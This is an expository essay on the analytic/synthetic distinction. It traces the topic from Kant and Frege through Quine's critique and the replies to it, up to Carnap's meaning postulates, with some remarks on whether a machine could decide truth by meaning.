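# The analytic/synthetic distinction and whether truth by meaning can be computed

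## What is truth by meaning, and how did Kant and Frege define it?

The analytic/synthetic distinction is a division of true sentences according to the source of their truth. An analytic sentence is true by virtue of the meanings of its words alone; the truth of a synthetic sentence depends also on how the world is. The philosopher Immanuel Kant introduced the two terms in 1781, the mathematician and logician Gottlob Frege gave them a new definition in 1884, and since the early 1950s philosophers have disagreed about whether any real division answers to them. The usual illustration is a pair of sentences with the same grammar:

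(1) All pediatricians are doctors.

(2) All pediatricians are rich.

Someone who knows that "pediatrician" means "doctor who specializes in children" can see that (1) is true without having met a pediatrician, but would have to look into incomes to check (2). It is probably true that some pediatricians are not rich, but anyone who insists that some pediatricians are not doctors seems not to understand the word. "Everyone who runs moves" and "Everyone who runs damages their body" differ in the same way. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), which treats such reactions as data and leaves open whether truth by meaning explains them.

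Philosophers cared about the distinction mainly because of mathematics. We find out whether fish sleep by looking at fish, but nobody defends "twice two is four" by reporting that pairs of pairs have so far always turned out to be quadruples. Mathematicians seem only to think, yet the physical sciences depend on their results. The puzzle is how thinking alone can give anyone knowledge of the world outside the thinker. If the truths of mathematics were like (1), the puzzle would shrink, because understanding the words would be enough to know the sentences are true. According to Bealer's *Analyticity* (1998), Kant assumed that knowledge of analytic truths has an especially transparent explanation of this kind.

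### Analytic, a priori, necessary

People easily confuse "analytic" with "a priori" and "necessary". A truth is a priori if we can know it without evidence from experience. A truth is necessary if it could not have been false. "Analytic" concerns meaning, "a priori" concerns knowledge, and "necessary" concerns what is possible, so inferring one from another requires an argument.

Kant argued that experience teaches us that a thing is so, but never that it could not be otherwise. He therefore took necessity to be an infallible mark of a priori knowledge. He did not conclude that all a priori judgments are analytic. He held that "Everything that happens has a cause" is a priori but synthetic, and how such judgments are possible became a central problem of his philosophy.

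In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam separated necessary truth from a priori truth. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but if it is, then arguably nothing made of anything else could have been water, so this truth is necessary without being a priori. Someone who fixes the length "one meter" by pointing to a certain stick in Paris knows without measuring that the stick is one meter long. This a priori truth is not necessary, because the stick might have broken and never served as a standard. Facts about meaning may therefore explain how we know that a sentence is true without explaining why it could not have been false, and most of the later debate has concerned knowledge.

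### Kant's two characterizations

Kant spoke of judgments and concepts where later writers speak of sentences and words. In Lumen Learning's English text of *The Critique of Pure Reason*, a judgment is analytic when its predicate belongs to the subject "as somewhat which is contained (though covertly)" in it. Kant's example is "All bodies are extended." Thinking of a body already involves thinking of something that takes up space, so we can find the predicate just by becoming conscious of what we think in the concept. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic because weight is not part of the mere concept of a body, and we need observation to add it.

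A few lines later Kant describes the same discovery differently, writing that one extracts the predicate from the concept "according to the principle of contradiction", the principle that nothing both has and lacks the same property. Anyone who denies that bodies are extended contradicts themselves.

Kant appears to treat containment and contradiction as two descriptions of one thing. Jerrold Katz, an American philosopher of language, showed in 1988 that they come apart. Consider:

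(3) Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue.

Denying an "or" sentence means denying both halves, so denying (3) means denying that bachelors are unmarried, which is a contradiction. Sentence (3) is therefore analytic by the contradiction test. It is not analytic by the containment test, because the concept of a bachelor does not include the color of the moon. Any sentence, true or false, can follow the "or" and the result will still pass the contradiction test, so that test admits infinitely many truths that the containment test excludes. Katz later built a theory of meaning on containment alone.

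Containment also has problems. The Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano complained in the nineteenth century that it is a metaphor, and that it fits only judgments of the form "All A are B". *A Kantian Reply to Bolzano's Critique of Kant's Analytic-Synthetic Distinction* (Stang, 2012) defends Kant against both objections. Stang reads Kant as meaning literally that one concept is part of another. This reading has to limit which parts count, because the concept "bachelor" is part of the concept "son of a bachelor", yet not every son of a bachelor is a bachelor. Stang also holds that Kant's fuller account, which rests on the principles of identity and contradiction, covers judgments of many other forms. He may well be right about Kant, but the more the account relies on the contradiction test, the harder it becomes to exclude (3). Kant probably did not notice this tension because the logic he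 knew was little more than Aristotle's theory of the syllogism, in which the two tests hardly differ.

The contradiction test also presupposes knowledge of what words mean. A 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "married bachelor" has the same explicit form as "harried bachelor", which is not contradictory. The contradiction appears only when we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". So we cannot use the principle of contradiction to learn that bachelors are unmarried by meaning, because we need that information to find the contradiction.

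Kant applied the test to arithmetic and concluded that 7 + 5 = 12 is synthetic. He argues that the concept of a sum of seven and five contains only the thought of uniting the two numbers into one, not the thought of which number results. To get to twelve, we must go outside the concepts and use intuition, the direct presentation of a particular thing, for example by adding the five fingers of a hand one at a time to seven. He thinks this is more obvious with large numbers. He grants that mathematicians reason by the principle of contradiction, but says this doesn't make their results analytic, because a synthetic truth can follow by that principle from another synthetic truth. He concludes that arithmetic is synthetic and, because it is necessary, a priori.

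In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*), Frege rejected Kant's appeal to large numbers. The sum 135664 + 37863 = 173527 is not obvious, and Kant would count that in favor of its being synthetic. Frege thought the sum must have a proof, since otherwise no one could come to see that it is true. He also doubted that anyone has an intuition of 37863 fingers. Kant has a partial reply to this last objection. In a later chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he remarks that we can hardly survey an image of a thousand things, and he identifies the thought of a number with the representation of a method for producing such an image by adding unit to unit. So he needs only the procedure of counting, not a picture of 37863 fingers. Frege can then ask which truths guarantee that the procedure gives the right answer.

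### Frege's definition

Frege distinguishes how we arrive at a judgment from what justifies it. Someone may learn a theorem by guessing, from a teacher, or by counting on fingers, but whether the theorem is analytic depends on its proof, traced back to the primitive truths on which it rests. If the proof rests only on general laws of logic and on definitions, the truth is analytic. If it must use truths from a special field of knowledge, such as geometry, the truth is synthetic. The proof also determines whether a truth is a priori, meaning its proof uses only general laws that neither need proof nor can be proved, or a posteriori, meaning its proof must appeal to particular facts. Frege thought he was only stating accurately what Kant had meant.

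To apply the definition to (1), we need logical truths, which are sentences that stay true however we reinterpret their non-logical words, such as "doctor" and "child", while logical words such as "all", "or" and "not" keep their meanings. The derivation is as follows.

1. Start with "All pediatricians are doctors".
2. Take the definition: a pediatrician is a doctor who specializes in children.
3. Put the defining phrase in place of the defined word: "All doctors who specialize in children are doctors".
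4. Test the result by changing its non-logical words uniformly. With "cats" for "doctors", "chase" for "specialize in" and "mice" for "children", it becomes "All cats that chase mice are cats", which is true.
5. No other choice of words does any better at producing a falsehood, since the pattern is "All A that stand in relation R to B are A", and whatever is A and something more is A.

The sentence in step 3 is a logical truth, and (1) becomes that sentence when we replace the defined word with its definition, so (1) is analytic. The argument needs step 2 because (1) is not itself a logical truth. If we apply the reinterpretation test directly to (1), replacing "pediatricians" with "mice" and "doctors" with "cats", we get "All mice are cats", which is false. The difference between (1) and (2) therefore comes entirely from the definition.

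This account drops Kant's notion of containment, a change Frege welcomed. He thought Kant had undervalued analytic judgments because Kant pictured a concept as a list of features, from which one can only take out what one has put in. Frege held that better definitions have consequences nobody can see in advance. He wrote that these consequences are in the definitions as a plant is in its seed, not as a beam is in a house. Sentence (3) poses no problem on this view, because it is analytic if it can be proved from logic and a definition, and it can.

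The difference shows in a case that containment handles badly, "An ancestor of an ancestor of Bob is an ancestor of Bob". The mere thought of an ancestor does not seem to include this, but Frege found a definition from which it follows by logic alone. Call a property hereditary if everyone who has it passes it on to all their children. Then *a* is an ancestor of *b* just in case *b* has every hereditary property that all of *a*'s children have. Suppose that *a* is an ancestor of *b*, and *b* of Bob, and take any hereditary property that all of *a*'s children have. By the definition, *b* has it. Because it is hereditary, all of *b*'s children have it too, so by the definition Bob has it. This holds for every such property, so *a* is an ancestor of Bob.

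Not every case yields so nicely. Most people would put

(4) If something is red, it is colored

on the side of (1). To turn it into a logical truth we want a definition of "red" as "colored and so-and-so", on the model of "doctor and specialist in children". But what is the so-and-so? The only thing that narrows the colored things down to exactly the red ones seems to be redness itself, and a definition of "red" as "colored and red" is no definition. One could instead define "colored" as "red or yellow or blue" and so on, which makes (4) a logical truth at once. Then, however, the meaning of "colored" would depend on having a complete list, and a person who had never heard of magenta would attach the wrong meaning to the word. Neither route is convincing. If (4) is true by meaning, then some truths by meaning are not products of definition plus logic, and Frege's account is too narrow outside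 mathematics, the field he designed it for.

Substitution reduces a sentence to a logical truth but does not explain why the logical truth is true. Michael Devitt observed in 1993 that "All bachelors are unmarried" is true partly because of the link between two words and partly because "All unmarrieds are unmarried" is true, and the latter does not look like a fact about vocabulary. The article *Die Dichotomie analytisch-synthetisch bei Frege unter Berücksichtigung von Kant* makes a similar point against Frege, arguing that if "analytic" means provable from logical axioms and definitions, then something other than proof must explain the status of the axioms and definitions themselves. Frege considered the laws of logic the most general truths and never claimed that they are true because of what words mean.

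### What Frege hoped to prove about arithmetic

In a letter that Heck (2019) quotes, Frege announced that the first principles of computation "can be proved from definitions by means of logical laws alone". Philosophers call this thesis logicism. If it is true, Kant was wrong to call 7 + 5 = 12 synthetic.

Frege's criticism of a proof by the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz shows what such a proof requires. Leibniz had defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and had argued that 2 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. Frege pointed out that leaving out the brackets hides a step. By definition, 2 + 2 is 2 + (1 + 1), but Leibniz needs (2 + 1) + 1 to reach 3 + 1. Going from one to the other requires the general law a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, which is not among his definitions. For arithmetic to be analytic, that law must also have a proof from logic.

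Mathematicians often skip steps like this one because they look obvious, and Frege worried that the skipped steps might rely on intuition without anyone noticing. To prevent this, he had invented a notation, the *Begriffsschrift* or concept-script. Its proofs use a few fixed forms, "nach Art einer Rechnung" (in the manner of a calculation), and every step must follow rules set in advance. In 1884 he claimed only to have made it probable that arithmetic is analytic, since certainty would require the full derivation in the concept-script.

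Even a complete derivation might not have refuted Kant, since Frege's logic was so much stronger than Kant's. By putting one quantifier inside the scope of another, Frege can state that between any two points of an ordering there lies a third. MacFarlane (2002), in *Frege, Kant, and the Logic in Logicism*, notes that this can't be expressed in Kant's logic, so Kant would have had to draw a line and imagine dividing it. Kant might then have answered that much of what Frege called logic was really mathematics. MacFarlane still thinks the disagreement is genuine, because both men understood logic as the rules that bind all thinking, whatever it is about. But what counts as analytic under Frege's definition depends on what counts as a law of logic.

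The derivation itself failed for a different reason. Frege had defined numbers by means of the extensions of concepts, an extension being, roughly, the collection of things that fall under a concept. The formal version of the project, two volumes that he published in 1893 and 1903, therefore needed a law about extensions, Basic Law V, which is the center of the theory set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic*. According to this law, concepts F and G have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both:

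ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if, for every x, x is F if and only if x is G.

In 1902 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction. Let R be the concept "extension of some concept under which it does not itself fall", and let *r* be the extension of R. Suppose that *r* falls under R. Then *r* is the extension of some concept under which *r* does not fall. By Basic Law V, the same things fall under that concept as under R, so *r* does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose that *r* does not fall under R. Then *r* is the extension of a concept, namely R, under which it does not fall, so *r* does fall under R, which is again a contradiction.

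In Frege's logic, as in the usual modern one, every sentence follows from a contradiction. His laws therefore prove both 7 + 5 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 13, so deriving a sentence from them is no evidence that it is analytic. MacFarlane judges that the paradox defeats one way of deriving objects such as numbers from logic, but doesn't show that every way must fail. Either way, Frege's definition of "analytic" still stands, though he lost his proof that arithmetic satisfies it.

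### Two questions for a machine

If a definition depends on proof from stated premises, by rules that work like a calculation, a machine might be able to apply it. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step without judgment. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer in every case.

Suppose someone has written down the meaning rules, that is, the definitions and whatever else is supposed to fix what the words mean. Can a machine then decide, for any sentence, whether it follows from them? For (1) this is easy, because the machine only has to substitute the definition and examine the pattern. In general it is not easy, even with a notation like Frege's. A machine can check a proof that someone has written out in that notation, but finding out whether a proof exists is harder, because a search that has not yet found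 one may just need to run longer.

The other question is whether a machine can tell which sentences are rules of meaning, and from what evidence. Suppose a machine has sentences (1) and (2) but no definitions. Both have the form "All P are Q", and both become false under suitable reinterpretation, so their logical form doesn't show which is a rule of meaning and which is a remark about money. Kant relied here on what we think in a concept, and Frege started from definitions he already had. Even a program that answered every question about consequences perfectly would still need a person to supply the definition of a pediatrician as a doctor who specializes in children.

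## Why did Quine say that definitions and synonyms do not explain analyticity?

Frege's account makes (1) analytic once someone supplies a definition of "pediatrician". W. V. Quine, a logician and philosopher at Harvard, asked what makes such a definition correct. He had doubted the analytic/synthetic distinction since his twenties, when he went to Europe to study with Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist. The logical positivists hoped to derive all our knowledge from logic and experience, and they relied on analytic truth to account for mathematics. In March 1933, after Quine had read part of one of Carnap's manuscripts, Carnap noted that Quine saw only a difference of degree between logical axioms and empirical sentences, with the axioms being the ones "we want to hold fast". Carnap added that Quine seemed to be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman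 Quine* quotes the note.

Quine made his criticism public seventeen years later, in a talk in December 1950 and then in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). One of the two dogmas he criticizes is the belief that analytic and synthetic truths are fundamentally different. In the first three parts of the paper, he examines the usual explanations of "analytic" and finds that each relies on a word that is no clearer than "analytic" itself.

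### Two kinds of analytic sentence

Quine doubts that we can explain "true by virtue of meaning" by treating meanings as things to which sentences are related. Meanings can't be the objects that words name, because "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both name Venus, and astronomers had to discover that by observation. The meaning of a general term also can't be its extension, the class of things it is true of. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but still differ in meaning. If meanings are some other kind of thing, we still have to know when two expressions have the same meaning. Quine thinks that if we could explain this, we would no longer need the meanings themselves, so he drops them and asks only about synonymy.

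He then compares two sentences that philosophers generally call analytic:

(5) No unmarried man is married.

(6) No bachelor is married.

Sentence (5) is a logical truth and (6) is not, but (6) becomes (5) if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". On this account, an analytic sentence is either a logical truth or a sentence that we can turn into one by replacing words with synonyms. Aune (2008), in *Empiricism and the A Priori*, points out that this is essentially Frege's definition, though Quine doesn't mention Frege in connection with it.

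In this paper Quine does not object to sentences like (5), because he can define logical truth by reinterpretation, without using the word "meaning". Sentence (6) troubles him because he needs the word "synonym" to classify it, and he thinks that word needs clarifying as much as "analytic" does.

### Where definitions come from

Quine argued that a dictionary definition can't explain why "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonymous. A lexicographer is an empirical scientist who records how people speak, and she defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because she believes speakers already treat the two as equivalent. Her entry may be excellent evidence that the expressions are synonymous, but it doesn't make them so. The same holds when a philosopher or scientist paraphrases a difficult term in familiar words.

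Some definitions improve on usage instead of recording it. Carnap called this explication. Suppose a legislator defines "child" as "person under sixteen". Speakers never drew the line there, so to that extent the legislator has created a synonymy by decree. Another legislator could have chosen eighteen. The two definitions differ in meaning, but either might do, because both agree with usage in the clear cases, counting a five-year-old as a child but not a forty-year-old. Quine argued that explication still depends on earlier synonymies, now between longer stretches of language, because an explication is acceptable only if each clear context, taken as a whole, keeps the meaning it had before.

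The remaining kind of definition introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stipulates that "schmuncle" is to mean "unmarried uncle". The two are synonymous because the word was invented to mean the same as the phrase. Quine accepts this kind of synonymy: "would that all species of synonymy were as intelligible." But few ordinary words began this way. He then considers whether definitions in logic and mathematics are different, since they look so exact. Logicians want a small basic vocabulary, which makes a language easier to reason about, and also a rich one, which makes it easier to use. Their definitions are rules for translating the rich vocabulary into the small one. But each rule either paraphrases an existing expression, improves on it or introduces a new one, so formal work adds no further kind of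 definition.

A definition therefore depends on synonymy, except when someone coins an abbreviation. Even the definition of "pediatrician" that a person gives a machine is a lexicographer's finding about how people use the word.

### The substitution test

Perhaps we can explain synonymy without definitions, by saying that two expressions are synonymous if exchanging them in any sentence never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quine takes this idea from Leibniz, and it is attractive because it relies only on the notion of truth. It has some minor counterexamples. "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" is true, but becomes false if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". The phrase "bachelor of arts" causes trouble as well. Quine sets these cases aside by treating a quotation or a fixed phrase as a single word whose parts cannot be replaced, though he notes that we then need an account of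 what a word is.

Quine is concerned only with "cognitive synonymy", the relation that lets us turn (6) into (5). It doesn't require expressions to have exactly the same poetic quality or call up the same associations, which no two expressions do. If we already understood "analytic", we could explain this relation by saying that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are cognitively synonymous just in case the following sentence is analytic.

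(7) All and only bachelors are unmarried men.

The substitution test is supposed to reach the same result without using "analytic". Quine first gives an argument that it succeeds.

1. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, even if we use "necessarily" so strictly that it yields a truth only when we attach it to an analytic sentence.
2. Suppose that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" pass the test, so that exchanging them never changes a truth into a falsehood.
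3. Then we may exchange them in the sentence of step 1, and "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is also true.
4. Given how we are using "necessarily", it follows that (7) is analytic, so the two expressions are cognitively synonymous.

The argument also works for the heart and kidney example. "Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true. Replacing the second "heart" with "kidney" makes it false, since nothing in the words rules out an animal with one organ and not the other. Still, Quine complains of an "air of hocus-pocus". The argument depends on "necessarily", and we explained that adverb by means of "analytic".

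Quine then considers a language without the adverb "necessarily". It contains only predicates, variables, "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", which he thinks would suffice for classical mathematics and most of science. The language is extensional, meaning that we can exchange any two predicates that are true of the same things without changing the truth of any sentence. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable in this language. So when "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are interchangeable, we learn only that (7) is true, not whether it is true because of meaning or because of the facts. A program with a complete catalogue of animals and their organs could run this test without error and still list the heart and kidney phrases as synonyms. We could prevent that by marking some sentences "necessary",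 but then we, not the program, would be sorting the sentences that are true by meaning from the rest.

Quine's argument assumes that understanding "necessarily" requires understanding "analytic". Russell (2014), in *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, explains that Quine was writing for people who believed this. As Kant had argued, we don't learn necessity from experience, and the positivists removed the mystery by saying that a necessary truth is simply an analytic one. They therefore couldn't use necessity to explain analyticity. Few philosophers since Kripke equate the two, so we might now understand "necessarily" independently and use it in the test for synonymy. I doubt that this rescues the test, though my reason is no longer Quine's own argument. In Kripke's sense, "Necessarily, all and only water is H2O" is plausibly true, so "water" and "H2O" would pass as synonyms even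 though they differ in meaning.

Aune also raises a problem about knowledge. Suppose we want to find out whether "All princes are royal sons" is analytic, so we ask whether "prince" and "royal son" are synonymous. We have to check that exchanging the terms preserves truth everywhere, including in "All royal sons are royal sons". Replacing the first "royal sons" with "princes" gives "All princes are royal sons", the sentence we began with. So we must already know that this sentence is true to complete the test.

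### How much the circle proves

We can use any one of the words "analytic", "synonymous", "necessary", "self-contradictory" and, in most of its uses, "definition" to explain the others, but Quine finds no way to explain any of them without relying on another. He calls his opponents' reasoning "not flatly circular" and compares it to a closed curve in space.

Russell gives an example of why this might be fatal. Define a *strice* as a number that divides a *grison* with no remainder, and a grison as a number that a strice divides with no remainder. Then 6 is a strice if it divides some grison. It divides 12, but 12 is a grison only if some strice divides it, so the definitions never settle whether either number qualifies. On her reading, Quine grants that philosophers use the word "analytic" and even that he knows the rule they mean to follow, but he thinks that rule, like the one for "strice",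 picks out nothing. This would explain why he concludes so much from a failed search for a definition, when Augustine couldn't define time and didn't infer that time doesn't exist.

The comparison is limited, because people know strices and grisons only through the two definitions. People do use words that mean the same, for example when they translate, and if this practice fixes how we apply "synonymous", then we can explain the word without relying on the other terms in the circle. Quine considered several ways to do this and rejected them, but he didn't prove that there is none.

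Morton White, a philosopher who had been discussing the problem with Quine, stated this limit explicitly. He published his own attack, *The Analytic and the Synthetic*, in 1950, before Quine gave his talk, and Quine credits him in his first footnote with having said much of what needed saying. White doesn't require a synonym for "synonymous" and would accept any clearer term that applies to the same pairs of expressions. His test case is the word "man", which philosophers used to say is synonymous with "rational animal" but only happens to be true of the same things as "featherless biped".

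Suppose anthropologists report that a tribe's word for "man" is synonymous with its phrase for "rational animal" but not with its phrase for "featherless biped". To check this, we point to coconuts, trees, horses and pigs, asking "Man?" each time, and the speakers always say no. Their answers favor neither hypothesis, because none of these things is a rational animal or a featherless biped. We could ask whether they are surer that a thing is not a man when it lacks reason than when it lacks two legs. But a yes would show only a difference of degree, and not wearing a derby hat would come somewhere lower on the same scale. White's most promising test is to see what people do when they learn that something they had called a man isn't a rational animal. They might withdraw the word at once, or they might consider giving up the belief that all men are rational animals. He suspects that this criterion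 is workable but puts the line in the wrong place, because people would also withdraw a word at once to protect any belief they hold firmly enough. He concludes that nobody has yet given a criterion, and that a suitable one would probably make the distinction a matter of degree.

### Grice and Strawson's defense

The best-known reply to Quine is Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They point out that philosophers who have learned the words "analytic" and "synthetic" from a few examples more or less agree about sentences they have never discussed. Someone who has followed the case of the pediatricians will probably put "All widows have been married" on one side and "All widows are lonely" on the other. They argue that if people apply a pair of opposed terms in the same way to an open-ended list of new cases, there must be some difference between the cases.

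They allow that the difference might not be the one philosophers think they are marking. An appealing but false theory might make certain sentences seem to have a property that no sentence has. But showing this would take an argument quite unlike Quine's, which is about faulty explanations.

Pigden offers something of the kind in *Two Dogmatists*. He thinks that the "analytic" sentences of the 1950s belonged to unrelated classes that a defunct positivist theory had grouped together. Philosophers could sort new sentences by their likeness to earlier examples, even though the examples shared no single property. This is a fair reply for mathematics and for the more adventurous "conceptual truths" of the time. It does less to explain the widows, where the agreement seems to concern just what a word means. Pigden accepts a small class of this sort. He follows Putnam, who reserved the term "analytic"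 for trivial synonymies such as "Bachelors are unmarried men" and their consequences, but he considers the class too dull to deserve serious philosophical attention.

Grice and Strawson also ask what would have satisfied Quine. He seems to want a strict definition that states what is common and peculiar to all analytic sentences without using any word from the same family as "analytic". But many useful words, such as "morally wrong" and "blameworthy", or "true", "false", "statement" and "fact", can't be defined without words from their own family. Few people would call these meaningless. Pigden, otherwise a severe critic of Grice and Strawson, agrees that the standard is too high. White's *Toward Reunion in Philosophy* (1956) concedes that lacking a definition isn't enough to condemn a term, but adds that some undefined terms are more obscure than others.

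Grice and Strawson argue that even if "analytic" can be dismissed as a philosopher's invention, "means the same as" is ordinary English. They add that if it makes no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, it can hardly make sense to ask what one sentence means, since two sentences mean the same just when a true answer to "What does it mean?" for one is also true for the other. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Russell quotes, thinks that this confuses the ordinary use of "synonym" with the philosophical one, because the words listed in a dictionary of synonyms aren't what philosophers have in mind. He is right about the dictionaries, but it doesn't follow that the stricter use is unintelligible. Russell observes that doctors are more careful than their patients about what they call arthritis, but may still be using the word in the same sense.

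Grice and Strawson try to explain a term in the circle without relying on the others. Suppose a neighbor tells you that her three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. You take this as an exaggeration, and if she insists that it is literally true, you don't believe her. But if the child then expounds the theory, answers questions about it and criticizes it, you have to admit that she was telling the literal truth. Now suppose she says that her three-year-old is an adult, and explains that she doesn't mean he is unusually sensible or has a condition that has made him fully developed already. You can't disbelieve her, because you don't know what she is claiming. Grice and Strawson think that, whatever creature she showed you, you would at most say that you now see what she meant.

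The contrast between not believing and not understanding does lie outside Quine's family of terms, and we could teach it to a person who had never heard of analyticity. I find it less decisive than its proponents did. Pigden says that the supposedly impossible case, a three-year-old adult, is possible. A dog is an adult at three, and if a child grew up as fast as a dog does, in body and mind, we might well call him an adult without feeling that we had changed the word's meaning. If so, our bafflement came from a very firm belief about how people grow. We would be similarly baffled by someone who said that there have never been any black dogs, which is clearly a sentence about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every defender of the distinction still faces the challenge of saying what separates analytic sentences from beliefs that we merely hold widely and firmly.

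Grice and Strawson are right about a smaller point. Quine says he can't decide whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and since he understands "green" and "extended", he blames the word "analytic". Grice and Strawson reply that we also hesitate over whether the sentence is true. We don't know whether to count a point of green light as extended, so the trouble is with the word "extended".

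Abbreviation raises another problem. If Quine understands the relation between "schmuncle" and "unmarried uncle" once someone has stipulated it, why can't the same relation hold between "bachelor" and "unmarried man", which nobody stipulated? Grice and Strawson compare him to a man who understands what it is for two things to fit together when a craftsman made them to fit, but claims not to understand it in any other case. Russell finds a reply in Quine's other writings. Stipulation is an event in a word's history and gives the sentence no permanent special status, so later writers may treat the sentence like any other. This limits what the positivists could do with abbreviations, since they wanted truths whose special status would last. I don't think it answers Grice and Strawson's objection, which concerns only what the relation is while it holds.

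Quine showed that explaining analyticity through synonymy, or synonymy through definition or substitution, doesn't explain either to a person who doubts both. Grice and Strawson showed that this failure doesn't make the words meaningless or the distinction unreal. Most philosophers seem to have sided with them. In a 2009 survey that Russell cites, 65 percent accepted or leaned toward accepting the distinction, and 27 percent rejected it or leaned toward rejecting it.

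Quine later softened his position. In a 1991 paper, which Aune discusses, he allowed that analyticity has a place in common-sense talk, for instance when we say that a disagreement is only about words. He also offered a rough definition. On this definition, a sentence is analytic for a native speaker who learned that it is true by learning the use of one or more of its words, and whatever follows from such sentences by analytic steps is analytic too. Aune gives the example of a boy called Tommy, who knows the word "married" but not "bachelor". He asks his mother, who tells him that a bachelor is a man who is unmarried, and he can then work out for himself that no bachelor is married.

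Quine still denied that anyone could draw even a vague boundary between analytic and synthetic sentences in general. He said that we mostly don't know how we learned our words and have no reason to think that we all learned them in the same way. Tommy learned "bachelor" from a definition. His sister may have learned it by hearing people call an uncle and a neighbor bachelors, but she is just as certain as Tommy that no bachelor is married.

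## Can the rules of a formal language settle which sentences are analytic?

Most people learned the word "bachelor" without a definition, and nobody recorded how they learned it. A logician who invents a formal language, however, can write down every rule for its words before anyone uses them, so if truth by meaning has a clear sense anywhere, it should have one there. In *Meaning Postulates*, Carnap (1952) defined "analytic" for such languages. He knew of Quine's doubts but did not share them. He left natural languages aside because he thought they raised problems of an entirely different sort.

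### State-descriptions

Carnap's method starts from atomic sentences, which apply a predicate to named individuals, as "Jack is a bachelor" does. A state-description is a conjunction that contains, for each atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. It completely describes one way things might be, and so determines whether each longer sentence built from the atomic ones with "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some" is true or false.

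In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap used state-descriptions as a fixed set of all logically possible worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. At that time, he counted a sentence as analytic exactly when it holds in all of them, and so is true whatever the facts are. Quine saw this as an adaptation of Leibniz, who had described the truths of reason as true in all possible worlds.

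A language with one name, "Jack", and two predicates, "bachelor" and "married", has two atomic sentences. Each may be true or false, so the language has four state-descriptions.

| State-description | Jack is a bachelor | Jack is married | Bachelors are unmarried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

Because Jack is the only individual, "Bachelors are unmarried" is equivalent to "If Jack is a bachelor, he is not married". An "if" sentence in this logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which happens in state-description 1. So "Bachelors are unmarried" is not analytic by Carnap's test, while "Jack is married or he is not" is, because it is true in all four state-descriptions.

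The rules so far cover only the logical words, so they do not exclude state-description 1, even though it seems impossible. Under these rules, "bachelor" and "married" are as unrelated as "bald" and "left-handed". Quine pointed out in "Two Dogmas" that the test works only if the atomic sentences are independent, so that the truth of one never excludes the truth of another. He concluded that state-descriptions give at best a reconstruction of logical truth. He added that Carnap knew this and had designed them mainly to clarify probability and induction.

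### Meaning postulates

Carnap's remedy takes one line. The author of the language adopts the following sentence as a rule:

(8) For every x, if x is a bachelor, then x is not married.

Carnap calls such a rule a meaning postulate. State-description 1 violates it, so we strike that one out. "Bachelors are unmarried" holds in the three that remain and is now analytic in this language. "Jack is married" holds in one of the three and fails in two, so it is synthetic. For the general definition, let P be the conjunction of all the postulates that the author of a language L has adopted:

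S is analytic in L if and only if S follows logically from P.

Equivalently, S holds in every state-description in which P holds.

Postulate (8) is much weaker than a definition. It doesn't imply that bachelors are men or identify what the two predicates stand for. Carnap thought it was enough to settle that "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, because that depends only on the two properties excluding each other. To find out whether "Jack is married" is true, we would also need to know what "married" stands for.

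Since a postulate need not be a definition, Carnap can deal with (4), "If something is red, it is colored", which caused trouble for Frege's account. Whoever sets up the formal language can adopt (4) itself as a postulate without defining "red". Explicit definitions then become a special kind of postulate.

Relations need the same treatment. Let "warmer than" be the only predicate in a language with names for two things, *a* and *b*. There are four atomic sentences, since each thing can be said to be warmer than itself or than the other, and hence sixteen state-descriptions. In some of them *a* is warmer than itself, and in some *a* and *b* are each warmer than the other. The logicians John Kemeny and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel independently noticed this difficulty. Two postulates remove it: nothing is warmer than itself, and if x is warmer than y and y is warmer than z, then x is warmer than z.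 Three state-descriptions remain, in which *a* is warmer, *b* is warmer, or neither is. No third postulate is needed to rule out two things each being warmer than the other. If they were, the second postulate would make each warmer than itself, which the first rules out.

Carnap did reject some candidate postulates. Suppose an author introduces the new word "soluble" with two rules: whatever dissolves when put in water is soluble, and whatever fails to dissolve when put in alcohol is not. Together they imply that nothing both dissolves in water and fails to dissolve in alcohol. That is a claim about substances, and table salt is nearly a counterexample. Carnap would therefore adopt only the weaker postulate that the two rules hold if no such substance exists. He later extended this approach to whole scientific theories.

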